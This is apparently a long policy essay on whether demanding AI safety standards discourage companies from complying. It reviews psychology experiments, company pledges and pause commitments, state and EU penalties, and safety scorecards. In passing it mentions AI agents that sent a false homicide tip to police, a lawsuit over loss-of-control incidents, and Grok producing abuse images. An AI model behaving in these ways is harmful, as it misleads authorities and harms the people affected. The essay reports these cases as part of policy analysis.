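Grodeck and Schoenegger warn that the argument may have left people with little attention for the short statement of obligation. They also note that they studied one decision about one pound. A further limitation for this report is that participants could meet the obligation with five pence, so the experiment tested stern wording rather than a demanding requirement.

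In a smaller test that they left out of the paper, the researchers varied the cost itself. At the end of the study, about 1,200 participants read about a pledge to give away either 1% or 10% of their income. On a scale from 1 to 5, those offered the 1% pledge rated their likelihood of ever taking it at 2.47 on average, compared with 2.0 for those offered the 10% pledge. The 1% group was also more likely to click a link to learn more (5.7% compared with 3.5%), though that difference could be due to chance.

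The larger pledge did put people off, but each person who takes it gives ten times as much. If actual pledges followed the same pattern as the clicks, the 10% pledge would bring in about six times as much money as the 1% pledge. Clicking a link is very different from giving for decades, so this only illustrates how a demanding standard can discourage many people and still produce more in total, as Alexander's pricing argument allows.

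Arguments with demanding conclusions can also persuade people to act. The philosopher Peter Singer compares ignoring distant poverty to walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond, and concludes that well-off people should give away a great deal. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which a version of his argument increased donations. Its effect didn't differ significantly from that of a picture of a single child in need. The experiment didn't test a less demanding argument, which might have worked better.

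Sachs (2019), in *Demanding the demanding*, reviews the evidence that predates these newer experiments on charity. Several philosophers had worried or assumed that people who hear about very demanding moral requirements will turn away from morality altogether. Sachs concludes that we shouldn't be at all confident of this and asks for more studies. He also tentatively suggests that people who accept a demanding ethical theory will come close to living by it.

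Schwitzgebel's survey counts against that suggestion, since most of the ethicists in it condemned eating mammals but ate them about as often as other professors did. Rating a practice as bad on a questionnaire may not amount to accepting a theory in Sachs's sense. But if accepting a theory requires living by it, his suggestion is true by definition, so he needs a way to tell who has accepted a theory before seeing how they behave.

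### Hard goals

Acceptance also matters in research on goals at work, where psychologists can measure it separately from performance. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002) summarises 35 years of this research. People with specific, difficult goals usually do better than people who are just trying to do their best. Harder goals also tend to produce better performance than easier ones, by between half and four-fifths of a standard deviation in the meta-analyses the paper cites. Performance stops improving when people reach the limit of their ability, and it can fall if they are no longer committed to the goal.

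This is strong evidence against the idea that hard goals generally demotivate people, but it is compatible with Alexander's salesman, who has no reason to commit to his target.

In *Effect of Goal Acceptance on the Relationship of Goal Difficulty to Performance* (1984), Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon looked for the point at which harder goals start to hurt performance. They gave 140 technicians and engineers a test of perceptual speed, with goals of varying difficulty. Participants did better with harder goals as long as they accepted them, but once they rejected the goals, they did worse as difficulty increased. This is probably the closest laboratory match to a standard so high that it stops motivating. The effect of difficulty depended on whether people accepted the goal, and they could stop accepting it whether many or few of them were missing it.

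Managers can influence whether employees accept a hard goal without lowering it. Locke and Latham report that goals assigned by a manager work about as well as goals employees help choose if the manager explains the reason for them, but less well if the manager just gives a curt order. An AI company that wants its engineers to take a very hard security target seriously should therefore explain which attackers the target is meant to guard against and why they matter.

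Locke and Latham add that a hard performance target can make people do worse on complex tasks they don't yet know how to do, because they scramble for results instead of looking for a good method. A goal of finding methods works better for such tasks. Much AI safety work is like this. For example, nobody knows how to detect reliably whether a model is deceiving its developers, so requiring companies to test several detection methods by a set date may be more useful than requiring reliable detection by then.

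In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017), Michael Shayne Gary and colleagues had participants run a simulated company with either a moderate goal or a stretch goal, meaning one that seems nearly impossible. A few of those with stretch goals did extremely well. Many others abandoned the goal and set a lower one, or concentrated on avoiding bankruptcy. Stretch goals didn't improve average performance, but they made the results much more uneven and led people to take more risks.

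Such uneven results would be much more suitable for research that rivals can copy than for accident prevention. Gary and colleagues' participants were also individuals playing a game, though the game was about managing a firm.

People can also respond to a hard goal by pretending to have met it. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma asked students to make words out of sets of letters and then check their own work. Students who missed a specific target were more likely to overstate their results than students told to do their best. This happened even when no money depended on the target, and the effect was strongest among those who had only just missed.

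Ordóñez and others later used this finding in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) to argue that managers prescribe goals too freely. Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied too much on anecdotes. But the experiment itself seems hard to dismiss for AI companies, which often run and grade their own safety tests. A numerical threshold gives them the same opportunity the students had, so outsiders should give priority to checking results that only just pass.

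### Preaching a standard and breaking it

Jillian Jordan and colleagues, in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), found that people thought someone who criticised a bad act was less likely to commit it. Participants found such criticism more convincing evidence of good behaviour than a direct claim to behave well. When the critic turned out to do the same thing, they judged him more harshly than someone who had lied outright about his own conduct. In one case, they judged someone who condemned illegal music downloads and then downloaded music illegally more harshly than someone who downloaded it without comment.

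Honest hypocrites, who admitted to the fault they condemned, escaped this penalty, but confessing to an unrelated failing didn't help. A company that breaks its own testing rule is therefore unlikely to get much credit for saying that it still has a lot to learn.

Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, measured how much people prefer those who condemn all lying to those who admit that it is sometimes acceptable. In the first of six studies, 1,021 people read an interview with an invented political candidate from their own party. Some read that he thought lying was never acceptable, and others that he thought it sometimes was. All then learned that he had made a false claim about the source of his campaign money.

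Participants thought the candidate who had condemned all lying was more of a hypocrite, but they were more willing to vote for him and rated him about half a standard deviation more moral. Across the first five studies, which included economic games as well as imaginary scenarios, the gap in moral ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations.

The explanation seems to be that people used the candidate's stance to predict his future honesty, even after they had caught him lying. Saying that lying was sometimes acceptable made him seem less hypocritical, which helped his moral rating a little. But it also made people expect him to lie more in future, which hurt his rating more than four times as much.

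Participants weren't just favouring people who shared their views. In two small pilot surveys of the public, only 8% and 10% said that lying is never okay, and even later participants who held the looser stance themselves rated people lower for taking it. Participants penalised people less for saying that lying is "rarely" okay than for saying it is "sometimes" okay. They also rated people who took the looser stance lower than people who took no stance.

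Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that someone who breaks a standard fares best if he never mentioned it, worse if he preached it, and worst if he said that breaking it was fine. This ranking is only rough, because it combines experiments on different kinds of behaviour.

Silence is the safest choice for a company that expects to fall short, which supports part of the overexposure argument. SB 53 removes that option for large developers. Its penalties also give companies a reason to avoid strict policies, despite their reputational appeal, because strict promises are the easiest to break.

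A company can promise less than it says is needed without loosening its standard. If it describes the protections a model needs and admits that it may go ahead without them, it has more in common with Jordan and colleagues' honest hypocrites than with Huppert and colleagues' flexible candidate, who approved of some lying. The public may not notice the difference, though, because a promise that looks weaker than last year's may remind people of the candidate who made excuses for lying.

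The findings above concern how people judge hypocrites, but preaching a standard might also weaken the preacher's own effort. Psychologists have a related idea called moral licensing, that people who have shown good values feel freer to behave badly afterwards. In some experiments, just expressing good intentions made people more selfish in dictator games. But Schwitzgebel points to signs that researchers published positive results more readily than negative ones, and a systematic replication of one well-known licensing experiment found an effect of only 0.1 points on a 7-point scale. In other experiments, people behaved better after recalling their good deeds. Together, these results give little support to the claim that endorsing a standard makes people try less hard to meet it.

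### What carries over to companies

A participant who waits at the red light loses some money, but nobody else gains it. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, and its investors can press the board to change course, so it might give up on a costly rule much sooner than a person would. But participants in many of these experiments were anonymous and would never meet again, whereas a leading AI company acts in public for years and may have to explain its decisions to journalists, governments and its own staff.

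A change of 10 percentage points is a solid finding in a sample of 2,500 people, but among the dozen companies with published frameworks it amounts to roughly one company, and an average gives little indication of which one. The loss may be tolerable if a minor developer with weak models stops trying, but if the developer with the most dangerous model does, the rest of the industry's compliance may not help much. Imitation could also be stronger among AI companies than among strangers online, because the companies watch one another closely and compete for the same staff.

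Goal research should apply fairly well to the people inside a company, many of whom work towards targets much like those in the studies. But people in the same company can disagree about whether to accept a goal. The board might endorse a security standard that the engineers consider hopeless, or refuse to fund one that they believe in. Anthropic's leadership backed ASL-3, and staff had a clear list of things to build, which is roughly the combination that Locke and Latham would recommend.

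Resources can matter as much as belief. In *The Paradox of Stretch Goals* (2011), Sim Sitkin and colleagues argued that seemingly impossible goals most help organisations that have recently done well and have money and people to spare. They added that struggling organisations are the most tempted to set such goals, though they are the least able to benefit from them. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that the same demanding standard could push a rich laboratory to do more and lead a struggling one to give up.

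The work on hypocrisy applies more directly, because customers, journalists and job applicants are people judging what someone has said. But participants in these experiments judged individuals. They may have read a candidate's stance as evidence of his character, and a company's stance might be weaker evidence, since the executives who wrote it can leave. Participants also gave up very little by disapproving. Someone who thinks badly of an AI company may keep using its model because it is better or cheaper than the alternatives.

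Employees have more leverage than most customers. A researcher who joined a company because of its safety promises can object to a launch, refuse to work on it, or leave for a competitor. So even if a company's board doesn't mind being called hypocritical, the company may have to respond if enough of its staff mind. It is less likely to have to respond when every competitor has broken similar promises, because a disappointed researcher has nowhere better to go within the industry.

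## How companies have kept voluntary commitments, with and without penalties

Since 2023, AI companies have made enough public promises for outsiders to compare the ones they kept with the ones they dropped. Some took almost no effort to keep, while others could have delayed a company's main product, and until 2026 hardly any carried a legal penalty. If demanding standards are the problem, we would expect companies to have kept the easy promises and broken the hard ones, whereas if the problem is a lack of penalties, we would expect them to have been careless with the easy ones too.

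### The White House pledges of 2023

Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share safety information, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to work on major social problems.

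In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's wording. They looked for evidence in what each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

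OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average score is 53.3% in the results of the final version (October 2025), 54% in its abstract, and 52% or 53% in other versions.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The results section of the final version gives the average as 22.9%, but no company scored above two-thirds, so the other five could not have raised the average above 21%.)

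Protecting weights from serious thieves is one of the most expensive items on the list, so the "too demanding" explanation predicts this low score. But companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. Cost and visibility are easier to separate in other indicators. The counts in this table come from the study, while the ratings of cost and visibility are rough judgements.

| What the company promised | Companies credited, of 16 | Likely cost | Visible to outsiders? |
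|---|---|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 | Low | Yes |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 | Low | Yes |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 | Low | Partly |
| Test for all the risks listed in the pledge | 2 | High | Partly |
| Share information with the government | 2 | Moderate | No |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | High | No |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 | Low | Yes |

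Cost explains some of this pattern, but it doesn't explain why no company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which is cheap for a large technology company. OpenAI also missed the points for reporting its models' limitations and appropriate uses. Low visibility can't explain these failures either, because these promises all involve telling the public something.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the low scores on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Companies averaged only 34.4% on this commitment, and eight scored zero. Yet bounties are fairly cheap, and companies have every reason to publicise them because outsiders have to know about a bounty to claim it.

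Companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably when they had a commercial reason to. Describing what a model can do advertises it better than describing its limitations. Wang and colleagues also think market forces explain why every company reported capabilities. Commercial motives can't explain everything, though, and the score of zero for public education may partly reflect strict scoring of a vague promise.

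Companies did much better on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. Half of them got full credit without doing anything because they don't make models that produce audio or images. But the other eight averaged about 84%, and six of those eight help run the industry body that develops a common technical standard for marking this content. A shared standard may have made the promise easier to keep, and no company had to bear the cost alone.

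### What a disclosure score can miss

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, public reporting. A company might protect its weights well and publish nothing about how it does so, because describing its defences could help a thief. If eleven of the sixteen companies kept a promise but only three of them published proof, the score would be 19%, about the same as the score for weight security.

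Companies can't use secrecy to excuse all of the zeros on weight security, since at least one company published evidence for each of the three indicators. The scoring was also unfair to some companies, because several of those with zeros largely don't develop models and may have few weights to protect.

Disclosure scores can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it.

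Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* describes a similar problem a year after the first pledges. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told the outlet that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks. How much a vague promise requires therefore depends on how a company interprets it.

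It is also hard to tell whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fit the commitments better. If so, those companies' higher scores mostly reflect things they were already doing when they signed.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

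The main promise at Seoul was easier to check, because each company had to publish one document, a safety framework, by 10 February 2025. METR's first comparison of such frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, and the March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve. The deadline carried no penalty, but it seems to have got a good number of companies to publish.

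It had much less effect on the rest. In December 2025, METR still listed twelve frameworks. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia, which joined later, seems to have published its framework shortly after the deadline. xAI's full framework was six months late.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty eventual signatories, including all three Chinese companies, as having failed to publish a framework. METR lists only six, because it treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

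The companies had promised more than publishing a document. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project found that ten of the original sixteen companies had missed at least one part of the commitment. It gave six an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, some of which draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many of the promises too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at other companies would score three times the median, but still only 54%.

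### How the pause commitments weakened

The pause commitment was the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this part but said regulation would have to back up the commitments.

In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both. By July 2026, four of these six companies had weakened or eliminated their pause commitments, according to the reviewers quoted by Axios.

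Clauses that could let companies out of their commitments had begun to appear much earlier. Google DeepMind revised its framework on 4 February 2025, just before the Seoul deadline. In the new version, Google describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025 and can now relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI is supposed to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

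Meta probably weakened its commitment in the first half of 2026. In its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. The reviewers' criticism in July 2026 suggests that Meta had changed this by then.

If the descriptive-norm argument is right, companies will loosen their promises after watching others fail to keep theirs. The timing fits this only loosely. Google added its condition before the Seoul deadline had passed, so it can't have been responding to companies that missed the deadline. OpenAI's clause covers something a rival might do in future. Gallagher reports that when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He was worried about how fast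 competitors were moving, which is different from deciding that broken promises had become normal.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI continued to publish safety frameworks while weakening their promises to pause. If companies had generally stopped taking safety promises seriously, we would expect them to have neglected the easier ones, such as publishing frameworks, as well. This suggests that the disadvantage of falling behind mattered more than the bad example set by others.

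Imitation may still have played a part. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and Google and OpenAI added conditions about other developers within six months. They may have copied the idea of an escape clause, or reached it independently because they faced the same competition.

### A race with a penalty for cheating

If companies break these promises because they fear falling behind, a penalty that also applies to competitors could help companies keep them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) analyzed this using a mathematical model of a race between two AI developers.

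In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which deducts *c* from its payoff and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which deducts nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, *s*. The two developers share a small benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish, after about *W* rounds' worth of safe progress, wins a large prize *B*, which they split if they tie. But a developer that played UNSAFE may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

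The table below applies their formulas to developers that always make the same choice, using the values from their charts (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000) and an assumed 50% chance of disaster. Each number is a developer's average gain per round.

| Its own choice | If its rival is safe | If its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 51 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 76.2 | 38.5 |

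Each developer gains more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, so both cut corners and end up with 38.5 instead of the 51 they would get if both were safe.

With these values, this conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers tend to choose safety without any rule. Below it, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because faster progress makes up for the occasional disaster, so punishing all unsafe development would make both worse off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they want to avoid it because regulators often can't tell in advance how risky a new technology is.

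Under the proposed voluntary pledge, each developer can offer to play SAFE before the race begins, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses can play UNSAFE without punishment. If a developer breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that does the punishing may also slow itself down.

Han and colleagues simulated populations in which some developers kept their pledges, some cheated, and others refused to pledge. Some of those who kept their pledges also punished cheats. Developers tended to copy whoever was doing best. Where safety was needed, pledges backed by penalties led to more of it than penalties alone did, and they did not suppress risk-taking where it was worthwhile.

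In the main examples, the penalty cut a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe developer. Being caught could therefore make a developer lose the race.

The model also gives some support to the view that penalties matter more than how demanding a standard is. The burden of being safe depends mostly on how much speed a developer gives up. If an unsafe developer is 10% faster instead of 50% faster, the risk at which developers choose safety on their own falls only from about 78% to 70%, so a much less demanding standard makes little difference.

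But this result depends heavily on assuming that the winner takes the whole prize, however small its lead. An AI company that releases a model a month after its rival can still sell it. If coming second is worth something, lowering the cost of safety should do more good than it does here.

Punishment in the model depends on knowing that a developer has broken its pledge, but outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company has run a promised test. A disaster in the model also harms only the developer that caused it, whereas a real one could harm people who had no part in the race. A risk worth taking for both developers could therefore still be terrible for everyone else.

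### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry's trade associations ran a large safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. The Canadian association created it after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, and its American counterpart adopted it in 1988. American members had to commit to its codes, but in its early years the programme had no explicit penalties for those that ignored them.

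Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used US data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of their sectors. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

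The study is useful here because the companies had years to comply and outsiders could measure the results. It suggests that getting most of an industry's big companies to sign up doesn't produce much improvement on its own. It can't show that penalties would have fixed the problem, because no comparable group of members faced them, and it didn't compare stricter codes with easier ones. Non-members may also have cleaned up partly because Responsible Care had raised expectations for the whole industry, in which case the comparison would understate the programme's benefits.

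AI companies could be tempted to use safety pledges the same way, since a company with a poor reputation has the most to gain from looking responsible. If so, signing a pledge would be poor evidence that a company is careful.

### What the laws can punish

California's SB 53 adds a legal penalty to the kind of self-written framework that companies used to publish voluntarily. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does the same, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

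These fines are small for the leading companies. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in California's maximum penalty of $1 million in under half an hour. In Han and colleagues' model, by contrast, a company that cheated could lose the race. A fine may still bring bad publicity or investigators, but the money alone is unlikely to make a company delay a launch.

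The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could only begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, seek access to models and order their recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

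Companies can follow the EU's code of practice or show in some other way that they comply with the law. Those that sign the code must set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. The code gives them somewhat less freedom than SB 53, which requires a company to explain how it sets thresholds but mostly lets it choose them.

Companies had the same duties before and after enforcement began in August 2026, so comparing the two periods is a fairly good test of whether penalties matter. If they do, compliance should have improved around then. The attack on Hugging Face a month earlier complicates the comparison, because it also gave companies a reason to be more careful.

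The clearest attempt at enforcement by late 2026 was California's December lawsuit against OpenAI over loss-of-control incidents. It came too late to explain how companies behaved for most of the year. If the case depends on whether OpenAI followed its own framework, companies may conclude that their published promises have consequences, but they may also respond by promising less.

A company that can freely lower its own threshold can avoid both the fine and the cost of compliance, which is a serious problem for the view that only penalties matter. Anthropic's separate, thinner document for SB 53 shows how easily this can happen, whatever the company's motives. Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. She points to financial auditing, where a specialist nonprofit sets the accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight.

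Gallagher also discusses Dean Ball's view that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to know which standards are best. Ball may be right about technical details, but some requirements, such as letting an outsider check test results before a launch, wouldn't need a new law for every new model.

### A low bar at the White House

The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to what critics of demanding standards recommend, because all the companies that signed it could probably meet it. It is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. It contains no danger threshold and no promise to pause.

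Much of the accord describes things the signatories were already doing. All six had published safety frameworks by December 2025, so they had at least the beginnings of the internal controls it calls for. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, formed in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised earlier in September to bring in outside evaluators. When reporters asked about the accord, Google said it already carried out appropriate testing, and Meta pointed to its recently updated standards and its work on how its board is run.

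The accord adds oversight for companies that had no external auditor or board committee. The internal team could also be a real change for xAI, where reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But the companies decide which controls to adopt and choose their own auditors. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says the accord lacks the specific guidelines on testing and transparency reports that the Biden-era pledges had.

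The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord more favourably, arguing that it gives companies room to adapt as AI changes and that auditors could find flaws before they cause harm. It also notes that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break their public promises. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but it concerns dangers to consumers, not breaches of the accord.

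If the FTC used the accord in this way, breaking a voluntary promise would carry a penalty. But Cato points out that the accord doesn't say what sanctions a company might face or who decides whether its controls are "robust". If a company doesn't know what counts as a breach, it can't easily weigh the consequences. Cato also worries that this vagueness gives the government too much discretion to punish companies.

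These expectations are unclear, as a case in October shows. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying the authorities and fixing the problem was "not optional", although none of the accord's four commitments covers disclosure. Officials can evidently press companies to do more than the accord requires, but in this case they pressed a company that had come forward.

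By early December, OpenAI had named its evaluators, partly because of the accord, but the companies as a group had only agreed on deadlines for hiring auditors. That is modest progress after two months, especially for companies this rich, and it gives little support to the idea that an easy standard will quickly produce more safety work.

Even if every company hires an auditor on time, the audits may not reveal much. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warns that evaluators can come under pressure from the companies that hire them. Auditors also check whether a company has followed its own controls, and weak controls are easier to follow. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its SB 53 document because, in her view, the company wrote it so that passing would be easy.

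## Whether public scorecards change what companies do

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, whereas with scorecards, outsiders pick the criteria, grade every company whether or not it agrees, and publish the results. A bad grade carries no fine, so a scorecard can influence a company only by affecting its reputation or revealing a problem it hadn't noticed. The best-known scorecard sets its top grade so high that no company has come near it, which makes it a fairly good place to look for the demotivation that critics of demanding standards predict.

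### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute publishes the index about twice a year, with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff sent nine companies a 35-question survey in April and gathered public evidence until 3 June. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers look at | Best grade in Summer 2026 |
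|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks and responses to serious incidents | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable danger thresholds | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | A credible plan for controlling very capable systems | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting and positions on regulation | B+ |

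Seven outside experts then read the evidence for the domains they know about and give each company a letter grade, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Reviewers grade against an absolute standard, so all nine companies could in principle get an A.

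Because the domains are weighted equally, the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing. Two of those ten have little to do with how safe a model is. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute lists among its projects, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. A company can therefore earn a little credit by cooperating with the institute that grades it or by supporting the institute's politics, although survey answers also give the reviewers more information.

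Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes one reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants proof that a company can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of its AI to one in a hundred million. He says companies admit the risk could be one in ten or worse. If an A in existential safety requires anything like that proof, no company will get an A soon.

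### Results from four editions

The index has covered six, seven, eight and then nine companies. Z.ai appeared under its former name, Zhipu AI, in the first two editions.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
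| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Some of these changes are too small to mean anything. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. In one passage, the Future of Life Institute's full report still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. If one reviewer had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in one domain, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.02, probably enough to restore the C+.

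The reviewers also changed. Eight experts graded the winter edition, according to a press report copied by Longterm Wiki. By the summer, two had left and one had joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much reviewers disagree or whether the newcomer is harsher than the people who left.

xAI's fall is too large to put down to rounding. A winter D means it had scored at least 1.0, so it lost at least 0.35 points. Reviewers criticised reports that its Grok model had generated sexual abuse images of children and had been "used to nudify people". But the summer edition was also the first with a separate indicator for serious incidents, which gave reviewers a new place to mark xAI down. And xAI didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the index began, which left them with less evidence in its favour. Its conduct probably did get worse,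 though the grade can't tell us by how much.

Meta would have climbed from sixth place to fourth even if its score hadn't changed. Its D in the winter means it already had at least 1.0, and every other company with a D that winter fell below 1.0 in the summer.

Meta did improve in some ways, answering the survey, testing its models more, and explaining in more detail how it identifies risks. The reviewers link its change of attitude to a leadership reshuffle. The institute also notes that Meta, xAI and the three leading companies all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Either the reshuffle or the deadlines could explain Meta's improvement, even if the index had no effect.

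More companies answer the survey than before. Three seem to have answered in summer 2025, and five did in the winter. Five answered again in summer 2026, although one more company was asked. Those five got the highest overall scores, and all three companies that failed were among the four that didn't answer. Some of this is circular, since answering earns credit. Companies with good practices to report may also be more willing to answer.

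The standard may also have shifted slightly. In the summer, the institute gave reviewers a summary of new state laws, including SB 53, as a reference for what companies already have to do, and told them it wasn't a marking scheme. But a practice that looked generous when it was voluntary may look like the minimum once a law requires it, so a company could lose marks without doing any less.

### The transparency index

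The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is easier to interpret because it consists of a hundred yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses. These include where the training data came from, how much energy training used, and how the company deals with misuse. Each yes earns one point. Two researchers score every answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time.

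| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that sent in their own report | none | 14 | 7 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information and let companies dispute the results. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped comparisons with competitors would motivate companies to improve. The following year the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts they had never published.

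Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same hundred indicators as the first edition, published about six months earlier, so stricter or looser questions can't explain the rise. However, the 14 companies that took part were volunteers from the 19 that the researchers contacted. Some disclosures also took little effort. For example, several companies gained points by clarifying that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

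The 2025 edition allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers scored the same companies on the same questions twice. They sent each of the 13 companies a draft of its scores and gave it a chance to respond before finalizing them. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. This is decent evidence that companies will respond to a low score when someone shows them exactly which points they are missing.

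The higher scores are weaker evidence that companies changed how they develop AI. Some of the extra points came from researchers correcting things they had overlooked, and a few came from making their scoring more consistent. A company can also describe an existing practice in an afternoon, whereas building a new one may take months.

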